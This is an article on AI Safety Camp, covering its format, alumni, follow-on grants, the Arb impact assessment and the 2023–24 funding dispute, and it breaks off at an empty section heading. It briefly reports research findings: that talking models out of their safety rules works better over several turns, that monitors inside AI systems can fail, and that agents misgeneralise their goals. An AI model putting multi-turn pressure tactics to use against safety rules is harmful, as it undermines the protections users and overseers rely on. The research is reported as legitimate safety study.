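# AI Safety Camp: its organisers' retrospectives, impact assessments and funding appeals

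## What AI Safety Camp is and what its organisers say it has produced

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a part-time online programme for newcomers to AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence. There is no syllabus, and participants join a small team and work on one project for about three months, alongside a degree or a job. The camp began in 2018 as a ten-day residential event and has reached its eleventh edition. Editions are numbered, so AISC9 is the ninth. The home page of the *11th edition*, which ran from January to April 2026, gives the workload as 10 hours a week with a weekly team meeting.

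Linda Linsefors, who holds a doctorate in physics, had the original idea for the camp and coordinated most of the research projects until she stepped back before AISC11. Remmelt Ellen, a co-founder of the Dutch branch of effective altruism (a movement that tries to find how to do the most good), was on the first organising team and looks after projects that aim to stop or pause AI development. Robert Kralisch, an independent researcher who led a team at AISC8, now looks after conceptual and technical research.

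Grants and private donors have funded AISC. The *AI Safety Camp* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, lists AISC's income up to July 2022 as $290,000 from the Future Fund, $180,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and $130,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The Future Fund's money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose collapse led to AISC's funding gap in 2023.

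### The first camp and the search for a format

In November 2017 Linsefors went to a conference in London hoping to find research collaborators. Within months a group of volunteers had booked a hostel in Gran Canaria. Ellen described what followed in *The first AI Safety Camp & onwards* (2018), written with Linsefors. Thirty-two people applied, the organisers accepted 25, and 21 could come. Participants proposed topics and formed five teams around the most popular ones. They then had about six weeks to prepare online. Some teams divided up the reading, while others drafted proposals and got comments from senior researchers.

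The ten days in April 2018 were mostly team research, with presentations on the fourth day and at the end. Midway through, the organisers scheduled sessions to get teams unstuck. A few participants found these surprisingly useful, but they took up daylight hours that teams wanted for research. The organisers recommended making them optional and moving them to the evening. They also recommended limiting teams to four people, because one team of five found its topic too small and split in two. The camp cost €11,572, or about €550 per person, not counting some items the organisers paid for themselves.

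Soon after the camp, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed to fund one team's further work, and another team was writing a paper. At least two participants had changed their career plans towards AI safety, and eight more reported greater motivation or confidence. Many of the others were already junior researchers or had settled their career plans before they arrived. The paper, on reinforcement learning when other parties can predict the learner's choices, appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2021, more than three years after the camp.

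Two difficulties with the Gran Canaria camp mattered for later editions. Matching people to topics was awkward because the organisers were choosing both at once. Senior researchers were also slow to answer requests for advice, so their answers might come too late if the organisers waited until the topics were fixed. Writing earlier would have meant contacting specialists in the wrong subjects.

The camp's format kept changing. Ellen, in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, a request for money on the public funding site Manifund, rates AISC3 and AISC4 lowest in quality. He was burned out during AISC3, held in a Spanish hotel, and AISC4 had to move online in a hurry when the pandemic began. *Applications for AI Safety Camp 2022 Now Open!* invited people who did not yet feel able to pick their own research problems to work on ones that established mentors such as John Wentworth and Beth Barnes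 would propose and supervise.

### The research-lead format

Since AISC8, in spring 2023, each project has started from a plan by one person, called the research lead or, in later editions, the "project lead". Linsefors (2024), in *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*, describes the yearly cycle. In September the organisers invite plans from people with some research experience. A year of doctoral study or participation in an earlier AISC is enough, and the idea need not be original. In October the organisers comment on every plan, and the applicants revise their plans.

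The organisers judge the revised version by asking how success would make the world safer, whether a remote team could do the work in three months, what harm the project might cause, and whether the applicant has the skill and time to lead it. They reject projects they expect to advance AI capabilities more than safety.

In November the organisers publish the accepted plans, and people apply to join the projects they like. Each lead then reads the applications, holds interviews and picks the team in December. Work starts in mid-January and ends in April with presentations. Leads work on the project as members of the team, and *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp Virtual*, the call for AISC10, requires each lead to work at least 10 hours a week.

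In *Funding case*, their December 2023 appeal, Linsefors and Ellen gave their reasons for the change. Choosing team members had been the most time-consuming part of running the camp, and central reviewers often could not tell whether an applicant suited a project that needed particular skills. Project leads usually know whom they want to work with for three months. The format also means that AISC does not compete with other programmes for established mentors' time, because the organisers look for thoughtful people who might become well-known researchers later. An alumnus of the 2022 edition made a similar point in a comment on Ellen's January 2024 post, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. The alumnus wrote that MATS, a selective full-time programme built around established mentors, could not have replaced AISC for them, and that the shortage of such mentors is one of the main limits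 on training new researchers. They suspected that 2022 was the only year in which AISC had many established mentors.

The new format relies more on the organisers' advice to leads, and Linsefors calls individual feedback on proposals the biggest bottleneck in the system. Project quality also depends heavily on the lead, who may be fairly new to the field, and the organisers have not been very selective. For AISC9, which they ran as volunteers, they turned down a third of the proposals for restricting AI development and a fifth of the rest. Chris Leong, who took part in 2020 and later led a project, praised the camp warmly in a comment on Ellen's Manifund page but wanted it to filter projects more, since newcomers are poorly placed to judge which directions are worth pursuing. Linsefors replied that a sensible account of a project's impact was already one of the main criteria. Selection has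 since tightened, at least on the research side. The organisers report on the donation page for the AISC11 season that Kralisch accepted 19 of 31 proposals.

The rest of AISC11's projects were in the Stop/Pause AI stream, which Ellen coordinates and which was called "do not build uncontrollable AI" at AISC9. This stream had about five projects in both 2024 and 2025, while the other had roughly five times as many. It doubled to ten projects for AISC11.

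### Alumni, papers and other outputs

By December 2023 the organisers had run 8 editions with 74 teams and 251 participants. AISC9 then took 159 people, well over half the previous total, with a staff of two. A year later Remmelt Ellen, Linsefors and Kralisch (2024) reported in *Funding Case* that alumni had founded 10 organisations and taken 43 jobs in AI safety.

The itemised list behind those totals shows 29 positions marked as jobs, one contract, at least 16 founders, and 11 internships or scholarships. The total of 43 jobs must therefore include some founders, interns or scholars, and any founders it includes also contribute to the count of organisations. Ten organisations on the list have an alumnus among their founders, including Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems, and BlueDot, which runs courses. The organisers trace only three to conversations at the camp: AI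 Safety Support, AI Standards Lab and Arb Research, the consultancy they later hired to evaluate AISC.

They also name seven papers. One, from AISC5, is described in the comments under *AI Safety Camp Virtual Edition 2023* as the most famous research to come out of AISC. It concerns goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The team used a video game called CoinRun, in which an agent learns to collect a coin that normally sits at the end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. It had learned to go to the end of the level, which in training had worked as well as going for the coin. Other papers deal with AI policymaking, people's views on how an AI's values should be settled, and a way of making language models resist harmful retraining.

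A public spreadsheet of outputs had more than 80 entries by AISC9. Most are blog posts, one paper appears twice, and several late entries are placeholders for work still in draft, so the spreadsheet is best read as a log of activity. Its comments give a more candid picture than the headline totals. For instance, a comment beside one series of posts from AISC4 gives Ellen's opinion that the lead writer, who was already working on the subject, would probably have written about as much without the camp.

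AISC10, in early 2025, had 32 projects and drew 405 applications. The results described here come from the teams' own summaries. One team tested whether language models could form and check hypotheses in toy worlds with randomised scientific laws, and found that the leading models of the time could, but not reliably. Another found that GPT-2, an early language model, relies on punctuation marks in several of its layers, while a DeepSeek model does so in only one layer and Google's Gemma in none. The team submitted this result to a conference. A third team showed that attempts to talk models out of their safety rules work better over several turns of conversation than in a single message. A team comparing human brain signals with the internal activity of GPT-2 found only small correlations, and wrote that these needed more experiments. Members of the Stop/Pause stream handed out flyers in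 San Francisco several days a week for three months and spoke with thousands of people.

The plans in *AI Safety Camp 11* are just as varied. They include a simulation of markets in permits for training large models, a study of when simple monitors inside AI systems fail, and organising work for Stop AI, an activist group that demands a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Erik Leklem, who worked on an AISC11 project about public mobilisation, wrote on the camp's page for its twelfth edition that it had been a big part of his move from a US government career towards full-time AI safety work.

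### Follow-on grants

The organisers also count the money that projects attracted after the camp. In December 2023 they put the total at $613,000, and a year later they put it at $1.4 million. The second figure comes with a breakdown by project.

| Edition | Project | Later grants |
|---|---|---|
| AISC1 | Bounded Rationality | $30,000 |
| AISC3 | Modelling Cooperation | $240,000 |
| AISC4 | Survey | $5,000 |
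| AISC5 | Pessimistic Agents | $3,000 |
| AISC5 | Multi-Objective Alignment | $46,000 |
| AISC6 | Language Models as Tools for Alignment | $10,000 |
| AISC6 | Modularity | $125,000 |
| AISC7 | AGI Inherent Non-Safety | $305,000 |
| AISC8 | Policy Proposals for High-Risk AI | $594,000 |
| AISC9 | Data Disclosure | $10,000 |
| AISC9 | VAISU | $10,000 |
| | Total | $1,378,000 |

The list includes eleven of the roughly one hundred projects that the first nine editions hosted, and the two largest account for about 65% of the money. Ellen himself leads the smaller of these two with the philosopher Anders Sandberg. It tries to show formally that artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI able to do most of what people can do) cannot be controlled. Ellen reports $305,000 in grants for the project, which matches the sum listed for the AISC7 project and is over a fifth of the total.

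SFF and LTFF, which both funded the camp itself, also supplied just under two thirds of the follow-on money. A grant from a funder that already believed in AISC is weaker evidence of quality than one from a funder with no previous connection to it. The policy project's funding is stronger evidence by this measure, since $200,000 came from Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety work, and another $200,000 from a fund listed as AISTOF.

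That project is also the strongest argument that the camp has made a difference. Koen Holtman led a team that turned academic work on AI risk into draft text for the technical standards under the European Union's AI Act. The team later launched AI Standards Lab, and one member thinks the lab would not exist without AISC. Ariel Gil, who also works there, guesses that without the project, full-time work in the field would have come at least a year later and the standards would be much weaker. But Holtman already sat on the European committee that writes the standards, so some of this work might have gone ahead in another form.

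Few other entries come with even that much. The lists include only the successes that the organisers know about, and some are missed. Lucius Bushnaq of Apollo Research pointed out in a comment that an earlier version omitted his AISC6 team's LTFF grant, and Ellen learned from the same comment that he had overlooked some of the alumni working at Apollo. The lists also leave out people who tried a project and left the field, or who would have found the same job anyway. Two members of the team that Tristan Williams led at AISC9 switched to working on AI safety, and at least one told him the project was a significant part of that step, but he said he had no idea what the counterfactual impact was. Working that out requires a comparison with what participants would otherwise have done. In its January 2024 assessment, Arb Research counted participants who had published nothing before the camp and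 then published at least one piece of work unconnected with their camp project.

The organisers would rather alumni had not taken some of the listed positions. The list has one job at OpenAI, one job and two internships at Google DeepMind, and a contract at Anthropic. The organisers consider work at OpenAI harmful on balance and are "seriously concerned" about positions at the other companies building AGI. Ellen worries that safety researchers help such companies make dangerous systems look safe, and he told a prospective donor that alumni going to OpenAI and DeepMind "would be a reason not to donate to us". Someone who thinks AI companies need more safety staff would count the same five positions in the camp's favour.

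## What outside assessments found

Two people assessed AISC in 2022 without being commissioned by the organisers. Charlie Steiner interviewed participants and mentors for *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022). Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, surveyed people about the resources they had used to learn about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

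Steiner, an independent researcher, had expected the camp's main value to be in letting people show employers their skills. He put that at 35% of the value, the research itself at 25% and learning at 15%. After the interviews, he gave the most weight, 35%, to testing fit, or finding out whether one wants to do alignment research at all. Showing skills came next at 30%, and research fell to 15%. Participants told him that the camp was short and that they had mostly wanted to produce something they could be proud of. They got little from their mentors, few of whom could spare much time.

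Many of the people Steiner met had already spent one to three years thinking about alignment. Some decided after the camp that the work was not for them, which he counts as a success. He warns that the camp attracts people who are already getting more involved in AI safety, so it is hard to tell how much of their later involvement is due to AISC. He does not give the number of interviews, and his percentages are best read as an informed impression.

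Filan's call for answers, *quick survey on ai alignment resources*, invited anyone interested in alignment or working on it, so the respondents selected themselves. Ninety-nine people rated only the resources they had spent more than half an hour on, using a scale from 0 (not at all useful) to 4 (extremely useful). AISC had the highest average, 3.4, with a standard error of 0.2. Conversations with researchers at conferences came next at 3.1, followed by the introductory course AGI Safety Fundamentals at 3.0. People paid to do technical alignment research gave AISC an average of 3.7.

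Filan does not report how many people rated AISC, but it can have been no more than 25, because he also ranked resources by average rating multiplied by number of raters, and AISC's total was at most 85. The same calculation gives no more than five raters among the paid researchers. These raters had also chosen to spend months on the camp, while someone rating a podcast might have heard one episode. Filan warned that when a small number of users all like something, it is hard to know whether other people would. AISC also did less well when he asked what people would recommend. Among professionals advising newcomers, it came fifth, behind the introductory course, a series of videos, a book and a podcast.

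### How Arb counted new researchers

Neither Steiner nor Filan estimated how many people would have stayed out of the field without AISC. Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, made this their main question. Sam Holton, the main evaluator, and Misha Yagudin started from a simple model of a research field:

field productivity = number of researchers × effort × productivity × allocation

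Allocation here means how well researchers are matched to projects. They argued that effort, productivity and allocation all have upper limits, while the number of researchers can keep growing. A short programme also probably does not change the other three for long, so they concentrated on new researchers. The argument about limits is weaker than it looks, because the factors multiply. Making every researcher 10% more productive is worth as much as adding 10% more researchers, at least until productivity reaches its limit.

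They surveyed participants from all the camps, and 24, about a tenth, replied. To avoid the bias in who answers surveys, they also looked up the careers of 101 participants in AISC4, AISC5 and AISC6. Those camps were all online and took place long enough ago for participants' later careers to be visible.

Of the 101 people, 21 (20.8%) first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting camp projects and their follow-ups. Holton and Yagudin then removed people with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, who might well have published anyway. That left 8 people (7.9%) who had plausibly changed career because of AISC.

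The survey gave a higher rate, with four of the 24 respondents (16.7%) calling AISC pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Eight more said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. If AISC converted none of the non-respondents, the rate would be 4 in 249, or 1.6%. The assessment later gives the number who called AISC pivotal as five, which would raise these two rates to 20.8% and 2.0%. Holton and Yagudin considered 7.9% the most reasonable figure and estimated, with 70% confidence, that future camps would convert 5–10% of participants.

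This estimate rests on only eight people. If the 101 are treated as a sample of the people such camps attract, 8 in 101 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 15%. That interval covers only sampling error, and the screening could also be wrong. It could overcount, because someone with no research record may still have been on the way into AI safety, as Steiner's interviews suggest many participants were. It could also undercount, because it misses experienced machine-learning researchers who moved to safety because of the camp, and anyone who went into policy or started an organisation without publishing.

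Holton and Yagudin named Fabien Roger, then at Redwood Research, as typical of the eight, and Alex Mallen, then at EleutherAI, as probably the most impactful. They also singled out Lucius Bushnaq of Apollo Research from the respondents who called AISC pivotal. Bushnaq wrote in a comment on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that without AISC there was a good chance he would never have entered the field. Holton had expected nearly everyone to be heading into AI safety anyway, and was surprised how many people credited the camp.

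Other survey answers point to smaller benefits. Fourteen of 20 respondents had listed their camp work on later applications, and two of them thought it had been crucial to getting grants or jobs. The median respondent had since been in contact with five other people from the camp.

### What a new researcher costs

Holton and Yagudin used the conversion rate to calculate the cost per new researcher from a year's budget. They assumed 100 participants a year, and the organisers had proposed budgets of between $60,000 and $300,000.

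| Annual budget | Cost per new researcher at 5% conversion | Cost per new researcher at 10% conversion |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| $300,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |

Their summary gives $12,000–30,000, the middle of the full range of $6,000 to $60,000. The organisers repeated the summary figure in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. Using the 4–15% interval instead of 5–10% widens the full range to about $4,000–74,000. At the survey's floor of 1.6%, the cost would be between $37,000 and $187,000.

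These are also planned budgets, not actual spending. The calculation uses the conversion rate from AISC4–6 but not the costs of those camps. AISC4 had only 32 participants besides its leads, while AISC9 had 130, so the calculation assumes that a much larger camp, at either budget, would convert people at the same rate as the small ones. It also leaves out participants' time. A hundred people working ten hours a week for three months put in about 13,000 hours, or 1,300 to 2,600 for each new researcher, although most of them presumably learn something from it.

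Holton and Yagudin compared AISC's cost with grants in the database of LTFF, which pays individuals to train or do research. LTFF's "upskilling" grants averaged $53,000 a year, and they estimated the cost of supporting a researcher at $80,000 a year. They concluded that AISC would cost about the same or less even if every upskilling grant produced a researcher who would not otherwise have joined the field. That is true of most of their range, but their pessimistic figure of $60,000 is higher than $53,000. AISC also gets people started, while an LTFF grant may pay for the year of training that follows. Holton and Yagudin call programmes at different stages complements, so a funder may need to pay for both to get one working researcher.

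Holton and Yagudin also compared paying an existing researcher $80,000 for a year with creating a new one for about $40,000. They do not explain the $40,000, which matches none of their four estimates. Which option is better depends partly on who pays the new researcher afterwards. If a government or a company does, the original funder gets the later research for free, but if the same funder pays, the new researcher's project has to compete for its money. A commenter called Rocket pointed out that a good new project would then displace the one that had only just qualified for funding, and Holton agreed. Adding researchers would also do little for the field if it was short of money rather than people. Holton and Yagudin could not tell which was scarcer, though Holton guessed that creating researchers was worth more than giving established ones extra funding.

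They had no comparable data for MATS. Marius Hobbhahn, who attended both programmes and later co-founded Apollo Research, guessed in a comment on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that AISC was less impactful but about 50 times cheaper. Linsefors took this to mean cost per participant, which she put at $600–3,000 for AISC and guessed was about $50,000 for MATS. If that guess is right, MATS would cost $50,000 per new researcher even if every participant became one. Cost per new researcher is a poor way to compare the programmes because it would favour AISC almost regardless of how well MATS performed.

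### Objections to the method

Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, made a related point in a comment on Holton and Yagudin's assessment. MATS sees much of its value in helping people who might have become safety researchers anyway to get there much sooner. The Arb count doesn't include this kind of benefit from AISC either. The most likely examples are the eight survey respondents who felt nudged, twice as many as called the camp pivotal. The value of that nudge depends on how much earlier they started or how much better they became, and the assessment has no figures for either.

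Kidd also asked how to share the credit when someone attends several programmes. Another commenter, jacquesthibs, had left a job and spent four months learning and working on an AISC project while also taking AGI Safety Fundamentals, then did two rounds of MATS and received a grant for independent research. If AISC and MATS each count this person as a new researcher, the field appears to have gained two people, and neither programme's cost per researcher includes what the other spent. Kidd suggested judging each programme by how well it turns people who understand the problem into people who can do research and get funded or hired. Funders could then put money into whichever stage was holding people up.

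Holton accepted this picture and described MATS as a next step for many AISC participants. Linsefors rejected it, along with every other pipeline model she had seen, because people's careers are less orderly than that. She wrote that one research lead from the previous year had joined somebody else's project as an ordinary participant, and that AISC also attracts established academics and software engineers who cannot leave their jobs. She admitted that she had no neat model to replace it. Her examples are a good reason not to assign AISC to a single stage, but the double counting remains, because it arises whatever order people attend the programmes in.

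The assessment also leaves out what research leads gain. Kidd believes the field's growth depends largely on how many people can plan and lead useful projects, and he reported that several MATS alumni credited AISC with helping them learn to do so. Holton thought this would be a valuable follow-up. He said he and Yagudin had generally treated effects they could not measure as negligible, to keep the estimate conservative. That is conservative for benefits, but they also assumed that AISC does no harm to participants or the field, which makes the camp look better. Linsefors herself mentioned a participant who regretted joining because they could have learned more by spending the time elsewhere.

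Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, thought the basic problem was treating all the camps as one thing when their format, leadership and participants had differed so much. Holton replied that he shared this concern, so he trusted the data on AISC4–6 more than the survey. Gavin Leech, a co-founder of Arb and a former participant, added that the report could have stressed more that its main estimates probably do not apply to other camps. He had benefited most from being encouraged to think he could do this work, and he guessed that this effect would be 20 times stronger in person.

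Holton's reply answers the objection only for past camps. None of the 101 people went through the later research-lead format, but Holton and Yagudin applied the group's conversion rate to camps that would use it. Oliver Habryka, who had evaluated the camp for LTFF, gave a similar reason for not relying on its past record. He thought the quality of research leads had fallen markedly.

One attempt to compare AISC with other programmes on a common scale depended heavily on its assumptions. A commenter pointed Holton to a model from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, that measures programmes in quality-adjusted research years. Holton assumed that each new AISC researcher would do ten such years of work and cost $30,000, which comes to 333 years per $1 million. Joel Becker replied that this was much too optimistic. The model values a research engineer at a tenth of a research scientist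 and discounts future work by 20% a year, so even an endless career is worth only five years of work today.

Holton redid the calculation, counting ten years as about 4.5 after discounting at that rate. He assumed that half of the new researchers would become scientists, and he ignored the engineers. That gave 333 × 0.45 ÷ 2, or about 75 years per $1 million. He noted that a three-year delay before newcomers started work would halve the figure again. The result still depends on the cost of $30,000 per researcher, and would be 375 years at $6,000 or about 38 at $60,000.

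Despite the name of the unit, nobody had measured the quality of the alumni's research. Holton and Yagudin avoided doing so because safety research is hard to judge, and they listed it as future work. The researcher Thomas Kwa objected that a few people produce most of the value in research, so the number of researchers is a poor guide to impact. He would have preferred to count the research that recent alumni went on to produce, but he did not have time. Linsefors agreed that this mattered and replied that AISC had some very successful alumni, but she was less sure how far they would have succeeded without it. If Kwa is right, one or two of the eight people Arb identified may account for most of the group's value, and an average cost per researcher could be badly misleading.

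In the LessWrong comments on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, Kwa judged one camp team's post in a field he knew. He rated it slightly below a post of his own that had taken nine person-weeks, and estimated that the team had spent 24 person-weeks on theirs. A team member put the figure at 12 to 15 and pointed out that they were beginners, working part-time and learning the subject as they went.

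### Whether the assessment was independent

Kwa also objected that AISC had commissioned the assessment. Ellen disclosed that the organisers paid Arb $10,000, from money they had raised separately. In a note added after publication, Holton and Yagudin acknowledged that Arb's directors, Yagudin and Leech, are both AISC alumni with friends in the community. The assessment also presents Leech as typical of the respondents who called AISC pivotal. Ellen said that Holton had no connection with AISC and that Leech had deliberately stood back and put him in charge. However, Yagudin is a co-author, and both directors and both organisers had the chance to comment on a draft.

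Commenters on the LessWrong version of *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* argued about how much it mattered that AISC had commissioned Arb's report. One thought it mattered a lot, because people very rarely bring themselves to publicly criticise whoever is paying them. One of the organisers answered that AISC was unlikely to hire Arb again whatever it reported. The commenter replied that evaluators still feel indebted to a client and have other clients to think about. Linsefors said that she and Ellen had asked for an honest evaluation, largely to test their own beliefs, and had not tried to influence the result, but she accepted that readers could not know this. Bushnaq agreed that a report commissioned by someone else would be better evidence, but wondered who would have commissioned it. Ellen advised taking the report "with a grain of salt" and looking for unsound premises.

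Arb's choice of figures does not suggest that it was trying hard to please. Holton and Yagudin could have led with the survey's 16.7% or the 20.8% who first published after the camp, but they preferred 7.9% and also printed the 1.6%. The step from 21 people to 8 is the most open to bias, because it depends on judging each person's career. Holton and Yagudin name only two of the eight, so readers cannot check the others.

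Linsefors expected a second report from Arb. For it, Arb was to interview the most successful alumni about how much AISC had mattered to them, and ask people who had attended several programmes how they would divide the credit between them. Searches did not find this report.

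## The near-closure of 2023–2024

When the organisers quoted Arb's cost estimate in January 2024, they were running AISC9 without pay and had no money for another edition. Their appeal for funds started a long public argument about why grantmakers had turned AISC down and whether those decisions had been right.

### How the money ran out

FTX's collapse in November 2022 meant that AISC might have to return grant money. Those winding up a bankrupt company can try to recover payments it made before it failed (clawback), so the organisers froze $255,000 to cover such claims. In June 2023 they had to freeze a year's salary for three staff as well. The operations coordinator left, and Linsefors and Ellen decided to run one more edition, AISC9, as volunteers. They still had $99,000 from SFF, but could spend it only on participant stipends, not organisers' pay. AI Safety Camp called this arrangement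 "not sustainable" in its call for applications.

Linsefors and Ellen published their funding case in December 2023, asking for their salaries for AISC9 and for money to run later editions. Their two example budgets, on Manifund's *10th edition of AI Safety Camp* page, are both based on $7,000 a month for each organiser.

| Item | Budget version | Normal version |
|---|---|---|
| Software and similar | $2,000 | $2,000 |
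| Organisers' salaries | $56,000 (2 people, 4 months) | $126,000 (3 people, 6 months) |
| Stipends | $0 | $185,000 |
| Total | $58,000 | $313,000 |

The stipends were $1,500 for each of 40 research leads and $1,000 for each of 125 team members. The organisers had guessed these headcounts from how much they expected the camp to grow. Stipends account for most of the $255,000 difference between the two budgets. In the budget version, the organisers would get projects started but give the teams no continuing support, and would have no time to evaluate or improve the programme.

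The organisers also listed ways the appeal might fail. There were fewer funders than before, and the organisers had spent little time networking or explaining their views to those who remained. They blamed this for their situation.

A month later the organisers had received one private gift of €5,000 and five pledges on Manifund totalling $7,000. On 24 January 2024 they published *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, which explained that unless pledges reached $28,000, Manifund would return the $7,000 and there would be no AISC10. With $28,000 they thought they could run a minimal camp, helping research leads for the first two and a half months and then leaving them to continue on their own.

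At the organisers' own rate, $28,000 pays two people for two months. Linsefors wrote in the LessWrong comments that Ellen had probably set the threshold hoping more money would come from elsewhere. If none did, she said, she would try to run something like an AISC and then probably quit. Replacing her would be hard, because the job needs both organising skill and knowledge of AI safety, and most people with both are busy.

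### Why the funders declined

At first the organisers could tell donors very little about LTFF's reasons. One person had assessed AISC for both SFF and LTFF in the previous round, but this time he was too busy. He had replied that he guessed he was not very interested in most of the projects, or in the "do not build uncontrollable AI" stream.

Oliver Habryka gave a fuller explanation in a LessWrong comment. He had looked at the plans for what he thought was the 2023 camp. The new format made each project depend more on its research lead, so he gave less weight to what earlier camps had achieved and more to his own opinion of the leads and their research directions. Almost none of them excited him. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were so few that he recommended against funding the camp at all. He was still happy with LTFF's grants to earlier editions, but he expected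 camps after 2021 to be substantially worse.

This is a coherent reason to discount a good record, but Habryka was judging plans, and he did not say which ones he liked. If he meant AISC8, the only edition to run in 2023, the plans included Koen Holtman's policy project, which later attracted more money than any other project in AISC's history. That success is compatible with Habryka's view that a small fraction of the teams were promising, but it suggests that funding only those teams, or funding every team so as to include them, might have been better than funding none.

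Ellen gave most of the reasons for Open Philanthropy's refusal when he answered questions under the funding case. He said that the funder's programmes supported individuals early in their careers, university courses, and schemes that selected highly talented young people. AISC fitted none of these, so the organisers had mostly not applied. Open Philanthropy declined a short application they sent in early 2023 for a grant to replace the FTX money. Ellen said that at least one other organisation had received the same answer.

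He had also heard that another training organisation had to choose research topics Open Philanthropy's staff liked in order to keep its funding, and he and Linsefors were not prepared to do that. He had also criticised Open Philanthropy online for supporting companies that were building AGI. He stood by the criticism but admitted it had been "quite in your face" and could imagine that the staff had disliked it.

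The claim about another organisation is hearsay, and Ellen is guessing about the effect of his criticism. The head of Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team, who had evaluated AISC, later wrote that its leaders' involvement in Stop AI protests had played no part in the decision not to fund it. That rules out an explanation others had suggested, but the team head did not give the actual reasons in that comment or mention Ellen's online criticism.

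Lucius Bushnaq did not think the refusals were strong evidence against AISC, because he had not been impressed by the funders' competence. A commenter who had "made a different call on AISC" agreed that whether a project gets grants is weak evidence of its quality, since few funders other than Open Philanthropy were left after FTX's collapse. The same person had assessed AISC for both SFF and LTFF, so even those two funders' views were not independent.

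### Whether stronger programmes had made AISC unnecessary

Thomas Kwa was less ready to dismiss the funders' decisions. In a comment on 25 January, he put the chance that they had a good reason at more than 30%. Colleagues had told him that the camp used to be good, but he had no particular reason to believe it still was. He asked whether anyone had written the case against AISC, and then made much of that case himself.

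He began with the competition. MATS had improved steadily over two years and was now more prestigious than AISC. Astra, a newer programme, also competed for applicants, and some people went straight to residencies at AI companies. He concluded that AISC should expect to miss the best applicants and might be wasting the time of experienced researchers who could be mentoring stronger people elsewhere.

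Linsefors accepted that AISC's participants were less talented on average. She recommended MATS to anyone who could get in, but thought that after MATS had made its selections there were still dozens of people able to mentor and hundreds worth mentoring. She argued that thinking only programmes like MATS were worth running required believing both that only top talent matters and that selective programmes never reject anyone worth accepting. She suspected the first belief was wrong but was not sure, and called the second "kind of insane".

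Her second condition is stricter than necessary for Kwa's argument to hold. A funder could accept that MATS turns away some good people and still doubt that enough of them join AISC, or gain enough from it, to justify the cost. Linsefors's best evidence was that some AISC participants later got into MATS, which she took to show that AISC supports people whom MATS does not yet recognise. Some of them may have applied to MATS only later, when they were ready. But another commenter pointed out that MATS asks applicants about previous research experience, which newcomers have to get somewhere.

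The difference in size supports Linsefors. MATS's retrospective on its winter 2023–24 programme reports 63 scholars and 20 mentors, while AISC9 had 130 team members at about the same time. The newer programmes had not reduced demand for AISC either. The organisers counted 229 team applications for 2022, 219 for 2023 and 222 for 2024, though these figures cannot show whether the strongest applicants had gone elsewhere.

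As for mentors' time, Linsefors pointed out that most research leads were not established mentors. She agreed that it was "not a trivial question" how inexperienced leads could guide inexperienced teams. But she argued that planning and leading one project is much easier than general mentoring, and that leads make up for much of their inexperience by working on the project alongside the team. Kwa later wrote that he might believe her explanation of why lower average talent was acceptable.

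Ellen objected more broadly to judging AISC by prestige, because he thought programmes could manipulate it. He even liked the name "AI Safety Camp" because it sounded unimpressive and would put off people looking for admiration.

### What low cost does to the argument

Marius Hobbhahn thought MATS had done more for him than AISC and expected AISC's projects to be of lower quality because its participants were more junior. He still wanted AISC to continue because an online, part-time camp let people find out whether the work suited them before making a large commitment, and because it was far cheaper than MATS. He guessed that MATS cost 50 times as much, and Linsefors's figures per participant give a ratio between 17 and 83.

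Peter Barnett, who took part in 2021 and had found the camp somewhat useful, showed why the price matters. Suppose a donor is 80% confident that only top talent matters and 20% confident in casting a wider net. Barnett guessed that AISC would still be worth supporting, at least on its smaller budgets, because the donor would lose little if the first view were right. This answers Kwa better than Linsefors's reply does, because it works even for someone who thinks Kwa is probably correct, but it assumes that the main risk is wasted money.

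The dispute over selectivity went beyond AISC. Ryan Kidd of MATS later argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that grantmakers had been too wary of letting new organisations grow. He recalled an influential 2022 memo that warned against building a mass movement because it would lower the field's quality. The leading AI companies then doubled or tripled in size each year, apparently without the same concern about quality.

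Alumni were AISC's most persuasive supporters. One of them, Bushnaq, disclosed that he was the private donor who had given €5,000. He had thought it "insane" that nobody was funding the camp. The project he began at AISC6 continued in another form at Apollo, where he thought four of the six people on his team had attended an AISC. Another former participant had learned at the camp that policy research was not for them, while their research partner had become a professional researcher.

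Bushnaq and Hobbhahn both attended before the research-lead format, so their experience does not address Habryka's worry that the camp had since declined. Bushnaq partly recognised this. He had looked briefly at the AISC9 projects and was surprised to find them no worse on average than the projects established mentors had proposed in his own year. Neither he nor Habryka had results from the newer teams to go on.

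### Papers

Kwa's second criticism was of the camp's recent research. All but two of the papers on AISC's Manifund page dated from 2021 or earlier. Of the two later papers, one had appeared in what he called a second-tier journal and the other at a workshop at the NeurIPS conference. He thought this was poor output for the latest editions, one of which had 52 participants.

Bushnaq replied that the page listed only eight papers in total, so the rate had hardly changed. Kwa counted six from the four years to 2021 and two from the next two years, a fall from 1.5 a year to one. One more paper in the later period would have removed the difference. Bushnaq concluded that the number of papers was a poor measure of the programme in either period.

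Linsefors made the more important reply, that the list left out everything alumni wrote after their camp projects. She considered training the main benefit and cited Hobbhahn's later publications. But he is an awkward example, since he had also been through MATS and said it had a greater impact on him.

Ellen said that the organisers did not push teams towards selective journals and conferences, and that most of the safety research people now valued had first appeared elsewhere. He treated papers as a "sanity check", and would worry if papers, grants and jobs all became rarer in later editions. Kwa answered that conferences let newcomers meet experienced researchers, and that peer review at least checks whether work is new, clear and competent. They can both be right, since a beginner may get a lot out of a project that is not worth publishing, but a donor would struggle to tell whether the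 three months were useful without some outside check.

### The dispute over Ellen's judgement

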